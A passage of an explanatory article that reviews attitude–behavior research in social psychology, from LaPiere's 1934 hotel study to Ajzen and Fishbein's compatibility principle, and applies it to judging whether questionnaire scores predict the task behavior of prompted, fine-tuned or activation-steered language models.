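# Attitude–Behavior Research as a Precedent for Measuring the Values of Steered Language Models

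## What does it take for a questionnaire to predict behavior?

Attitude–behavior research, a branch of social psychology, studies when people's answers to questions about themselves predict what they do. It began in the 1930s. In 1969 the psychologist A. W. Wicker reviewed the published studies and concluded that attitudes bear little relation to overt behavior. According to EBSCO's *Attitude-behavior consistency*, some psychologists then wanted to stop studying attitudes, while others noticed that attitudes had predicted behavior quite well in some of the studies Wicker reviewed and tried to find out under what conditions. Researchers working on large language models now face a version of the same problem.

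Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads a customer's mail and drafts the replies. A developer adds an instruction to put the customer's privacy before convenience. She gives the model a privacy questionnaire before and after the change, and its average score rises from 3.9 to 5.4 on a six-point scale. She concludes that the assistant will now disclose less. She may be right, but she hasn't yet checked what it discloses in the replies it drafts.

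Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, ran a test close to this imaginary case. They prompted a model to respect the privacy implications of its actions. The model classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, yet it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when it had a task to finish, such as writing an email. Both figures were measured with the prompt in place, so they don't show how much the prompt changed either one. Some instructions clearly change what a model does. When the same team made OpenAI's GPT-4o list every flow of information and judge each one before acting, its leak rate fell from 33.06% to 8.32%.

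### Attitudes, values, traits, intentions and behavior

An attitude is a person's favorable or unfavorable evaluation of an object or an action. Someone can have a favorable attitude toward a map app and an unfavorable one toward sharing her location with it. A value is a broad goal, such as security, that people use to guide their choices across many situations. Valuing security affects how she locks her door, where she keeps her savings, and what she does with her phone. Shalom Schwartz, the social psychologist whose theory of values dominates this field, makes the same distinction in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023). He writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, whereas attitudes usually refer to them.

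Schwartz adds that people rank their values by importance, because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, and work against hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. On this view, the trade-off among the relevant values guides the act. The developer's instruction is also a ranking, since it places privacy above something else instead of only describing it as good.

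A personality trait is an enduring tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way. For example, a conscientious phone owner tends to read the settings page that other people skip. Around the time of Wicker's review, the psychologist Walter Mischel similarly found little relationship between people's traits and their behavior. An intention is a stated plan or readiness to perform a particular behavior. In the intention "I will refuse location access when I install the app tonight," the behavior is refusing access.

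Researchers who study privacy in people measure attitudes and behavior with separate tools. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) lists one questionnaire for concern about online privacy (IUIPC) and others for attitudes and intentions toward common security practices. For behavior, it lists laboratory and field studies, which record, for example, how much people will pay for protection or how they respond to a permission prompt. The questionnaires are all self-reports, meaning they record what people say about themselves. A questionnaire's behavioral criterion is the action it is supposed to predict.

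The boundary between self-report and behavior is less obvious for a language model, because it answers questionnaires and carries out tasks in the same way, by producing text. Researchers usually count the model's output as behavior when its task is something other than describing itself, such as writing an email, issuing a software command or choosing among actions. Words such as "value" and "trait" also need to be redefined for models. In *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use them to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses, without making any claim about an inner mental state.

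### The Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Big Five inventories

Most questionnaires for language models come straight from human psychology. Ye and colleagues found that studies of values use Schwartz's theory of ten values more than any other, often through his Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ).

| Value | Central goal |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
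| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |

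Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values, such as power and achievement, next to each other and values that tend to conflict, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides.

Each item in the questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two without naming the value it measures. An item for power, for example, describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents read the question "How much like you is this person?" and pick one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all." Versions range from about 20 items to 57. The 57-item version covers 19 narrower values. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave this version to 959 Americans.

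To score the questionnaire, the researcher averages the ratings for each value and then corrects for the respondent's general level, most simply by subtracting the average over all items. A person who averages 5.5 on the security items and 4.5 overall gets +1.0 for security. A person who answers 5.5 to everything gets zero for every value because she has expressed no priority. The correction matters for language models because, as Ye and colleagues report, some tend consistently toward high or low ratings. Steering can also raise a value's raw score without changing its rank among the values.

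Privacy is not among the ten values, so the developer in the opening case would need a definition of privacy and then a questionnaire designed to measure it. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of prompts that rank one value above another, defines privacy as protecting personal or sensitive information.

The standard model of personality is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and other negative emotions). Respondents to the Big Five Inventory (BFI) rate statements such as "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable," usually on a five-point scale. According to *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025), the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO are the most common questionnaires in studies of model personality. Other instruments include a shorter, ten-item inventory and the BFI-2,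 which divides the traits into facets. Because results can depend on the instrument and the question format, *FATE-5* (2026), a study of personality control in models, uses one set of inventories for training and another for evaluation, and adds a test in dialogue.

### Correlation and explained variance

Researchers usually express how well a questionnaire predicts behavior as a correlation, written r. To compute it, they convert each person's questionnaire score and behavior measure into standard deviations from the group average, multiply the two numbers for each person, and average the products. The result lies between −1 and +1. At +1, behavior rises with the score along a straight line. At −1, it falls along a straight line as the score rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them.

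The square of r gives the share of the variance in behavior that the questionnaire accounts for. Variance, the average squared distance of people's behavior from the group average, measures how much people differ. With r = .30, the questionnaire accounts for 9% of the variance (.30 × .30 = .09). With r = .50, it accounts for 25%.

Those percentages understate the practical effect. If 100 people have high privacy scores, 100 have low ones, and half of the 200 refuse to let an app track them, then at r = .30, 65 of the high scorers and 35 of the low scorers refuse. At r = .50, the numbers are 75 and 25. A difference of that size is useful to a company that wants to know how a large group will act, but it is a weak basis for predicting what one person will do. Even at r = .50, a quarter of the high scorers do the opposite of what their score suggests, and the typical prediction error is only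 about 13% smaller than it would be without the questionnaire.

### Reliability and predictive validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gets consistent answers over time, across different wordings, and across items about the same thing. It has predictive validity if those answers predict the behavioral criterion. A model that gives itself the top score on every privacy item, every day, is perfectly reliable, but its answers could still be useless for predicting how often it leaks private information.

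In classical test theory, a questionnaire's correlation with any criterion, such as behavior, cannot exceed the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of .49 can therefore correlate with behavior at .70 at most. High reliability does not guarantee a high correlation.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that eight open models gave similar results across questionnaires, but that these results matched the models' likely replies to users poorly. They gave each model a long and a short version of the PVQ and of the BFI, and compared how the two versions ranked its values or traits. The average rank correlations were .74 for values and .77 for traits. The team then computed how likely each model was to produce various replies to real users' questions, using replies that earlier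 work with human raters had linked to particular values and traits. The rankings derived from these probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only .31 or lower on average. With only five traits to rank, the correlations for single models ranged from −.80 to .90, so the averages for personality are less reliable than those for values. The probability of a prewritten reply is also only a proxy for what a model would write freely. Still, a researcher who had seen only the agreement between questionnaires would have thought the models' profiles much more consistent than they were.

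Schwartz writes that people's reports about their own values might also be largely lip service, so it is critical to show that these reports relate to actual behavior. As evidence, he lists links between the ten values and voting, consumer purchases, choice of university major, delinquency and more. The list is broad, but it mixes behaviors with behavioral intentions, which are themselves self-reported.

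A questionnaire's predictive validity depends on which behavior it is used to predict. A privacy scale may predict who refuses tracking but not who shreds old bank statements. Prediction should be best when the scale and the behavior are equally general or specific, which psychologists call the principle of compatibility.

### How developers steer a model

Steering is any deliberate attempt to shift the values a model expresses. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. The prediction depends on that text and on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer can therefore steer a model by changing the text, the parameters or the calculation that produces the prediction from them.

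A system prompt changes the text by placing the developer's instructions, such as the sentence about privacy in the opening case, ahead of the conversation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh select which of the user's values to include in the prompt for each request. They multiply the user's corrected score on each value by that value's relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and include the two values with the highest products. This brought the model's advice closer to users' value profiles than a prompt with the full profile did.

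A persona prompt also changes the text, but it asks the model to answer as a described person or character, such as a retired teacher from Ohio or someone who cares deeply about tradition. The model fills in how such a person would speak and choose. Researchers like the method because one model can simulate hundreds of respondents.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on selected examples. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used pairs of replies to the same request and trained the model to favor the reply that strongly expressed a value over the one that did not. To save computation, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones for each value. Fine-tuning can succeed where a prompt alone has little effect. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) had a small model choose actions for a household robot according to a value named in the prompt.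 In scenes where that value conflicted with the model's usual choice, the model picked an action that matched the value 18% of the time before fine-tuning and 78% afterwards.

Activation steering changes a model's calculations without changing its prompt or parameters. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The developer records the activations for texts that express a value and for texts that do not, and uses the difference as a direction that represents the value. She then adds this direction to the activations while the model writes an answer, choosing its strength by trial and error. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh added more than two directions at once, each tended to have less effect and the text risked becoming less coherent.

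### Average agreement, ranking and change

"The questionnaire predicts behavior" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Predicting behavior can mean that answers and actions agree on average. If 60% of an app's users say they refuse tracking and 60% do refuse, the survey is right about the total but may be wrong about individuals, since the people who refuse may not be the people who said they do. Richard LaPiere's 1934 hotel study, the classic of the field, mainly compared answers and actions in aggregate.

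Prediction can also mean that respondents who score higher act accordingly. This is a claim about ranking, which r measures across a group. Ranking can hold even when average agreement fails. If every user overstates her caution by the same amount, the totals are wrong but r is unaffected. For language models, the meaning of r depends on who the respondents are. Ye and colleagues explain that some researchers treat each model as one individual and compare many models, while others treat a single model as a population and use persona prompts to create its members. The first approach gives a correlation across models and the second gives a correlation across personas, which measure different things.

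Finally, prediction can mean that when answers change, actions change too, and steering depends on this claim. The developer wants to know whether the prompt that raised the score from 3.9 to 5.4 also reduced leaks. If the assistant leaked in 30 of 100 test tasks before the prompt and in 12 afterwards, its actions changed along with its answers, but if it still leaked in 29, its actions barely changed.

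A questionnaire can rank people or models correctly by behavior without predicting how their behavior changes when their scores change. People who work in computer security may score high on a privacy scale and also refuse tracking, both because of their jobs, yet a poster campaign could raise everyone else's scores without leading any more of them to refuse. Similarly, heavily safety-trained models might score higher on privacy and leak less than other models, but that would be little evidence of what adding one sentence to the prompt does to any of them. A questionnaire might also track changes within each model even when it can't rank the models. If ten unsteered models all score between 5.2 and 5.4, their scores differ too little for the correlation r to be informative, but a strong prompt could still shift both the answers and the actions of each.

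Some of the evidence on agents' actions is encouraging. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate on-screen interfaces, found that naming a value in the prompt made actions consistent with it more likely in every model it tested. The study also describes cases in which an agent invoked the value but then followed a generic cue, such as citing universalism and clicking on a discount.

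A test of behavior change also needs cases where the model would otherwise have acted differently. Han and colleagues separated out these cases for ten models used in robotics, many of them small. The models picked an action matching the value named in the prompt 65% to 80% of the time when their default choice already served that value, but 13% to 25% of the time when the value conflicted with their default. Random choice would have matched about 20% of the time. A developer who tested only cases where the value and the default agreed would have credited the prompt with choices the models were already making.

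## What did LaPiere's hotel study show about attitudes and actions?

Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, doubted that researchers could learn what people do by asking them. In the late 1920s he asked people in France and England whether they would accept non-white guests, and compared their answers with hotel policies. The answers matched the policies, with more hotels excluding non-white guests in England, where people were less willing to accept them. But a hotel's policy is also a verbal response, according to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a Frankfurt University lecture on LaPiere's work. For his next study he went to see what hotels did when a guest arrived.

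### The journeys and the letter

Between 1930 and 1932, LaPiere traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, and American laws restricted their immigration, land ownership and right to marry people of other races. The three travelers visited 67 hotels, tourist homes and auto-camps (roadside lodgings for motorists) and 184 restaurants and cafes. Only one of these 251 establishments turned them away, and LaPiere described it as a "rather inferior auto-camp." He judged that the staff at 72 of the restaurants and cafes treated them with more than ordinary consideration.

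About six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to the establishment and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" He sent 250 letters and got 128 replies. He also obtained 128 replies from places the couple had not visited, to see whether the visits had affected the answers.

| Reply | Places visited | Places not visited |
|---|---|---|
| No | 118 (92%) | 113 (88%) |
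| Unsure, or depends on the circumstances | 9 (7%) | 14 (11%) |
| Yes | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

Nearly every place that wrote "no" had already served a Chinese couple, so the replies were wrong about the recent past as well as being a poor guide to the future. The visits also seem to have done little to soften the owners' answers, since places that had served the couple said "no" slightly more often than places that had not. Some later accounts wrongly put the letter before the journey. In that order, the replies would have been forecasts, and the owners could have changed their minds by the time the couple arrived.

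Missing replies can't explain the gap between what places wrote and what they did. Of the 250 places LaPiere wrote to, 122 never answered. Even if all of those had said "yes," 47% of the 250 would still have refused Chinese guests on paper, compared with 0.4% in person.

### Who replied, and about whom?

The most damaging flaw is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. A waiter or desk clerk served them, while an owner or manager probably answered the mail. If the clerk did not object to Chinese guests but the owner objected strongly, both could have acted on their own attitudes and still produced LaPiere's result. However, owners who felt strongly would presumably have instructed their staff to refuse Chinese guests, so one might expect more than one refusal in 251 visits.

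The letter also concerned a whole category of people, whereas the staff met two particular guests. The couple were charming and well dressed, spoke English without an accent and were, in LaPiere's words, "skillful smilers." Icek Ajzen and colleagues objected in 1970 that a question matching the actual visits would have described such a couple and the educated white man with them. An owner who pictured someone quite different could honestly have answered "no." But owners could also reply that it depended on the circumstances, and only 9 of the 128 did. LaPiere's presence doesn't fully explain why the couple were served either, because staff served them 31 times when he was not with them.

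Refusing by mail is also much easier than refusing in person. Frymier and Nadler (2017), in the persuasion textbook chapter *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, suggest that the staff's politeness, their wish to avoid a fuss or their desire for money may have outweighed their prejudice. These motives give an owner little reason to write "yes" to a stranger. The six-month delay matters less, since attitudes don't usually change that fast.

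The letter also may not have measured an attitude. LaPiere asked the owners whether they would accept Chinese guests, not how favorably they viewed such guests, so their replies were closer to statements of intention.

Neither the couple nor the staff gave informed consent. Firmin (2010), in *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study*, considers the study impossible to replicate today but credits LaPiere with opening social psychology to field research by measuring real-life incidents.

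### LaPiere's own conclusion

According to Frymier and Nadler, LaPiere concluded that attitudes did not influence behavior. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call this a common misinterpretation. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of social situation. By that definition, the staff showed their attitudes when they served the couple, and the discrepancy he found was between those attitudes and whatever the questionnaire measured.

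LaPiere complained that what researchers called social attitudes were seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation." *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes this line with approval. LaPiere accepted that an answer might indicate what the person would do, but he objected to assuming that it did without checking. In 1969 he looked back on the study with disappointment, because it had done nothing to discourage psychologists from relying on paper-and-pencil tests.

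If an attitude is a tendency to act, as he defined it, there is no room for a lasting mismatch between attitudes and actions, and only questionnaires can be wrong. Most psychologists instead define an attitude as an evaluation, which people may or may not act on. The same choice arises when a language model scores high on a privacy questionnaire but leaks private details. We can say that the model values privacy but fails to act on it, or that the questionnaire did not measure a value. The second description fits better with the practice of defining a model's values as systematic patterns in its responses, provided that those responses include its work on tasks.

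### Why the study yields no useful correlation

LaPiere's totals show that answers and actions disagreed on average, but they are almost no help in telling whether the places that said "no" were more likely to refuse the couple than the other places were. Researchers measure this kind of association between two yes-or-no variables with the coefficient phi, which is the ordinary correlation r calculated for a two-by-two table.

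Suppose that the auto-camp that refused the couple was among the 128 places that replied, and that it answered "no." This is the best possible case for the questionnaire:

| | Refused the couple | Served the couple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "no" | 1 | 117 | 118 |
| Gave another answer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1 | 127 | 128 |

To get phi, multiply the two numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

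phi = (1 × 10 − 117 × 0) / √(118 × 10 × 1 × 127) = 10 / 387 ≈ .03

So phi would be only about .03 even though the one place that refused the couple had correctly said that it would. If the auto-camp had given another answer, phi would be about −.30. These are the only two values possible with these totals. If the auto-camp never replied, phi cannot be calculated, because all 128 places that did reply had served the couple.

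The maximum possible correlation is so low because a correlation requires both measures to vary, and the owners' behavior hardly varied. Prejudice might have strongly affected which owners would refuse a shabbily dressed Chinese traveler arriving alone at midnight, but LaPiere's data could not have shown such an effect.

### Campbell's hurdles

In his 1963 essay *Social Attitudes and Other Acquired Behavioral Dispositions*, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that LaPiere's two results need not conflict. He treated the letter and the visit as hurdles of different heights. A prejudiced owner would find it easier to refuse a category of people by mail than to turn away a polite, well-dressed couple standing at the desk. The same moderate prejudice would therefore lead an owner to refuse by letter but accept the couple in person.

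School tests work the same way. Integration is harder than addition, so a student who can add but can't solve an integral is not inconsistent. It would be strange if she could solve integrals but not add.

In Campbell's view, a strongly prejudiced owner refuses Chinese guests both by letter and in person, a moderately prejudiced one refuses only by letter, and an unprejudiced one accepts them both ways. An owner would be truly inconsistent if they wrote that Chinese guests were welcome but turned the couple away. Only one of the 251 places turned the couple away, so by this definition there is at most one inconsistency in LaPiere's study, which was for decades the standard example of inconsistency between attitudes and actions.

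Campbell's argument shows that the results are compatible with a consistent disposition, but not that the owners had one. LaPiere did not measure how hard it was to refuse guests in person or by letter. If the only evidence that refusing in person was harder is that fewer people did it, the difficulty can't also explain why fewer people did it. There are good independent reasons to think it was harder, such as the lost income and the risk of a scene, but nobody knows how much they mattered. And if owners wrote the letters while clerks served the guests, the results don't describe a single person's disposition.

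A survey that measured no actions provides better evidence that circumstances matter. In *Attitudes vs. Actions Versus Attitudes vs. Attitudes* (1972), Howard Schuman reported on interviews with 640 white residents of Detroit in 1969. Only 13% agreed with job discrimination in principle, but 41% agreed when the question made it necessary for harmony within the firm, and 52% agreed when the question said that most white workers favored it. A general gap between words and deeds can't explain these differences, because all the answers were verbal. Schuman had put some of the pressures of a real situation into the questions, and the answers changed as actions might have.

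Campbell's argument also applies to the privacy test by Wang and colleagues, in which a model nearly always recognized private information but often leaked it during a task. Labeling a detail as sensitive is easier than leaving it out of an email that would be more helpful with it, so a moderate tendency to protect privacy could produce both results. It would be more puzzling if the model labeled details harmless but then protected them in its emails. The leaks matter to a developer either way, but what she should do next depends on their cause. If the model has a moderate tendency to protect privacy, she needs to strengthen it or make the task easier, but if it has no such tendency, there is nothing to strengthen.

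### From hurdles to a measuring scale

Campbell also wanted to use the hurdles to measure attitudes, by arranging acts from easy to hard and seeing how far each person goes. Someone who cares a little about the environment recycles glass and paper. Someone who cares more also cycles to work, and someone who cares a great deal gives up owning a car. Campbell proposed using the sociologist Louis Guttman's strict rule that a person who does a hard act must also do every easier one.

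Real people break that rule constantly. Someone may live without a car and forget to recycle. In 2010 Florian Kaiser and colleagues revived Campbell's idea with a more forgiving model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability that a person performs an act:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the strength of the person's attitude and δ is the difficulty of the act, including effort, money and social disapproval. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of performing the act. The chance is 73% when θ is one unit higher than δ and 27% when it is one unit lower. A stronger attitude can therefore make up for greater difficulty.

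A rough calculation shows how much harder refusing guests in person would have to be than refusing by letter to explain LaPiere's results. Suppose that all the owners were equally prejudiced. The odds of a "no" were 118 to 10 by letter and 1 to 250 in person. Refusing in person would then have to be about 8 log-odds units harder, enough to reduce the probability of an act from 98% to 2%. If the owners differed in prejudice, the difference in difficulty would have to be even larger. Such a large difference is possible, but it is a reason to suspect that part of the gap between the letters and the owners' behavior came from the study's other flaws, such as different people answering the letter and serving the guests.

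Campbell worried that his method was circular. A researcher who infers a person's attitude from their recycling can't then use that attitude to explain the recycling. In *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, Kaiser and Wilson (2019) answer that researchers should estimate the attitude from one set of acts and use it to predict other acts. They also count answering a questionnaire as an act, usually an easy one.

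Kaiser and Wilson tried this on data from the 1984 American presidential election. They combined 44 judgments and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale into a single scale and used it to predict how 1,376 people later said they had voted. With the scale, the probability of correctly telling a Reagan voter from a Mondale voter rose from .58 to .87. With two separate scales, one for each candidate, it rose to .88.

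The result shows that a questionnaire can predict an important choice very well, but it is weak evidence for the idea of hurdles. Kaiser and Wilson had not ordered the 44 items by difficulty in advance, as their method normally requires, and they call the data somewhat suboptimal for it. The votes were also self-reported. A secret ballot is a low hurdle for someone already at the polling station, so little kept voters from acting on their preference. A study of people who have to give up something substantial would be a harder test.

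### From Corey's students to Wicker's review

Stephen Corey's 1937 study *Professed Attitudes and Actual Behavior* made it harder to blame the design of LaPiere's study for its result, because Corey compared the answers and actions of the same individuals. He gave 67 university students a questionnaire about their attitudes toward cheating. Over several weeks he gave them five tests, secretly graded each one, and returned it unmarked for the student to grade. He measured each student's cheating by the difference between the two grades.

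Corey found a correlation of only about .02 between students' attitudes toward cheating and how much they cheated. Cheating depended much more on how well they had prepared. This is stronger evidence than LaPiere's, because the same people answered and acted, and five tests measure cheating more reliably than one. There was also enough cheating for a correlation to appear if one existed. But the students' need to cheat varied. A well-prepared student with a relaxed attitude toward cheating had few wrong answers to change, so her honest grades did not show what she would have done on a test she was failing.

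In 1969, Wicker reviewed 42 such studies, which covered attitudes toward ethnic groups, jobs, breastfeeding and other subjects. According to Frymier and Nadler, the correlations ranged from near zero to .60, but most were low. The average was about .15, which corresponds to just over 2% of the variance in behavior. In the earlier example of 200 app users, half of whom refuse tracking, a correlation of .15 would mean that about 58 of the 100 high scorers refuse, compared with about 42 of the 100 low scorers. Schwarz (2007), a survey researcher and not the Schwartz of the ten values, counts Wicker's review among the serious challenges to the concept of attitude.

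The correlations varied widely around the average, though. At r = .60, 80 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers would refuse tracking, so some of the questionnaires in Wicker's review were useful. Critics also pointed out that Wicker had relied mainly on laboratory experiments, which may not resemble the situations in which people act on their attitudes. Surveys outside the laboratory tended to find stronger and more consistent relationships. In a large study of American voters in 1960, for example, attitudes toward candidates were closely related to votes.

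Howard Schuman and Michael Johnson included such surveys in their review, *Attitudes and behavior* (1976), and reached a milder verdict. Most studies found a positive relationship, which Frymier and Nadler describe as small to moderate. Schuman and Johnson thought it was large enough to indicate that attitudes involve important causes of behavior, but too small for questionnaires to replace measures of behavior. LaPiere had made a similar argument in 1934, but he also suspected that questionnaires might not measure attitudes at all.

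Kraus's *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* later combined 88 studies and found that attitudes predicted future behavior substantially. The correlations were higher when people were certain of their attitudes, when they had direct experience with what the attitudes were about, and when the attitude and the behavior were equally specific, as Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had argued in their answer to Wicker. They were also higher when researchers relied on people's own reports of their behavior, which suggests that some of the correlation reflected agreement between two self-reports.

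## Why do specific attitudes predict specific behaviors?

Wicker partly explained the low correlations in his own review. Schulze and Wittmann (2003) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* that he expected a general attitude to predict a specific act poorly, and much higher correlations when the attitude and the act were equally specific. He drew on the work of Martin Fishbein. Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed this idea into the principle of compatibility, which they first called correspondence.

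### Target, action, context and time

Ajzen and Fishbein describe a behavior by its target, action, context and time, often shortened to TACT. The action is what a person does, the target is the object of that action, and the context is the setting.

Suppose a researcher wants to predict who will attend the worship service at St. Mark's Church next Sunday. The action is attending, the target is a worship service, the context is St. Mark's, and the time is next Sunday. The researcher could ask people to complete any of these sentences on a scale from "very bad" to "very good":

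| Item | Elements that match the behavior |
|---|---|
| "Religion is …" | None |
| "Worship services are …" | Target |
| "Attending worship services is …" | Target and action |
| "Attending worship services at St. Mark's is …" | Target, action and context |
| "Attending the worship service at St. Mark's next Sunday is …" | All four |

A devout woman may rate religion "very good" but skip the event because she belongs to another church. An atheist may attend because his daughter is singing. These reasons don't change what either person thinks of religion, but they do affect answers to the last item, because that item makes people think about the event the researcher wants to predict.

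The last item would poorly predict how many services people attend in a year. A regular churchgoer with the flu might give attending next Sunday a low rating and still attend forty other services. "Attending worship services is …" matches the yearly total better because neither specifies a place or date.

It can be hard to tell whether two measures match. Schulze and Wittmann give the example of an attitude toward eating low-fat food in the next two weeks. The action is specific and the time is limited, but the target covers everything from skimmed milk to salad, and the context is unspecified. A researcher who wants to write further questions at the same level can leave the context out, list many contexts, or choose a few typical ones. Nobody can say exactly how long the list must be, so Schulze and Wittmann treat compatibility as a matter of degree.

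By this standard, LaPiere's letter matched the hotel visits on action but not on target, context or time.

### Ajzen and Fishbein's review

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) used the four elements to re-examine the research that had discouraged Wicker and others. They collected 142 attitude–behavior relations from 109 studies and coded them mainly by target and action. They counted correspondence as high if both elements matched, partial if only one did, and low if neither did.

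| Correspondence | No significant relation | Low or inconsistent relation | High relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial | 20 | 47 | 4 |
| High | 0 | 9 | 35 |

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) concluded that attitudes are strongly related to behavior only when the two match in at least their target and action. Many of the studies that found weak relations had not met that condition. For example, a researcher would measure attitudes toward an ethnic group and then observe one kind of act toward one member of it.

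Biased coding may have made this pattern look cleaner than it is. Ajzen and Fishbein were testing their own principle on studies with known results, and coding the match between two measures takes judgment. Among the 44 high-correspondence cases, all 26 with appropriate measures showed a high relation, compared with 9 of the 18 with questionable measures, but it is easier to find fault with a measure that has failed. Still, a few generous codings would not be enough to produce a table in which 26 of the 27 poorly matched cases show no significant relation and all 44 well-matched cases show one.

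A larger problem is that the 109 studies differed not only in how closely the attitude measured matched the behavior, but also in topic, population and many other ways. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same people about the same subject at several levels of generality.

### Contraceptive pills and the Sierra Club

Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, did this with 244 married women in a Midwestern urban area, whom they surveyed three times over two years. One of the behaviors they studied was the use of oral contraceptives. Textbooks commonly give these correlations between the women's attitudes and their use of the pill over the two years:

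| Attitude toward | r | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 | 1% |
| Birth control pills | .32 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | .53 | 28% |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 | 32% |

Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*, a textbook figure based on the study, describes pill use as unrelated to general attitudes toward birth control. A woman who strongly favors birth control might not take the pill because she uses a diaphragm or her husband has had a vasectomy.

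Naming the pill raised the correlation by .24, and naming the act of using it added another .21. Naming the two-year period added only .04, which is too little to interpret because the 95% confidence interval around .53 runs from about .43 to .61, even if the calculation included all 244 women. These results fit Ajzen and Fishbein's emphasis on target and action, but they don't show that time is unimportant in general. A woman who thinks about using the pill probably has the next couple of years in mind anyway, whereas the phrase "attending worship services" doesn't bring next Sunday to mind.

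Even when the question matches the behavior, other factors can limit prediction. Davidson and Jaccard found that the relation between attitudes and behavior was substantially weaker over two years than over one, and also when women's attitudes had changed during the first year. The relation was also weaker when the outcome depended on events outside a woman's control. Having a child, the other behavior in the study, can depend on such events because a couple may try to conceive and fail. The women's level of education did not affect the strength of the relation.

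*Population psychology*, an earlier survey of 270 married women by the same researchers, found a similar pattern for intentions. The more the attitude and the intention differed in specificity, the more weakly they correlated.

Weigel, Vernon and Tognacci tested the principle in 1974 with the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. They measured people's attitudes toward a clean environment, toward conservation and pollution, and toward the club. Months later, they gave the same people a chance to volunteer for club activities. Attitudes toward the club were a much better predictor of who would volunteer than the broader attitudes were. They had not asked what people thought of volunteering, so matching the target was enough to improve prediction considerably.

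### Why matching helps

Some psychologists have regarded the principle as merely methodological. Schulze and Wittmann quote a complaint from 1992 that it is "not very exciting from a psychological point of view." Researchers can use the principle to write a question, but it doesn't explain why the answer should predict anything.

Ajzen and his colleague James Sexton later argued that attitudes predict behavior well when people draw on the same beliefs to answer the question as they do when they act. A question about birth control in general might make a woman think about overpopulation or her church's teachings, but when she decides whether to renew her prescription for the pill, she might think about side effects and cost. A question about using the pill would also bring up those concerns, so her answer would depend on much the same beliefs as her decision.

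This explanation also implies that a perfectly matched question can fail to predict behavior. A woman might answer it at home after careful thought, then make her decision in a hurry on the day she feels sick. Murray Millar and Abraham Tesser, who made the complaint about the principle, offered a related account. They found that attitudes predict behavior better when people focus on the same thing while reporting the attitude and while acting, either their feelings about the object or their reasons for liking it.

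### General attitudes and combined acts

A general attitude has to be tested against a general measure of behavior. Fishbein and Ajzen showed this in 1974 by asking students which of 100 religious acts they had performed. The students' attitudes toward religion predicted most single acts poorly but predicted the total across all 100 well. Both measures were self-reports, however, so a student who liked to appear religious could have raised both scores.

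Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, avoided that problem by observing what people did. They used an established questionnaire to measure the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town. Over the next eight months, they gave each resident opportunities to perform 14 acts, including signing petitions, picking up litter and recycling. The correlation between attitude and behavior averaged .29 for single acts and was .62 when they combined the acts into one index. The share of variance that the questionnaire accounted for rose from about 8% to 38%.

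The increase follows from simple algebra. Let k be the number of acts, a their average correlation with the attitude, and b their average correlation with each other. We convert the attitude scores and each act into standard deviations from the average, as in the calculation of r, and add up each person's acts into a total.

The covariance of two measures is the average product of their deviations. For the attitude and the total, it is the sum of the attitude's correlations with all k acts, which is k·a. The variance of the total has two parts. Each act contributes a variance of 1, which makes k. Each act also contributes its correlation with every other act, which adds k(k − 1)·b. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives the correlation:

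r = k·a / √(k + k(k − 1)·b)

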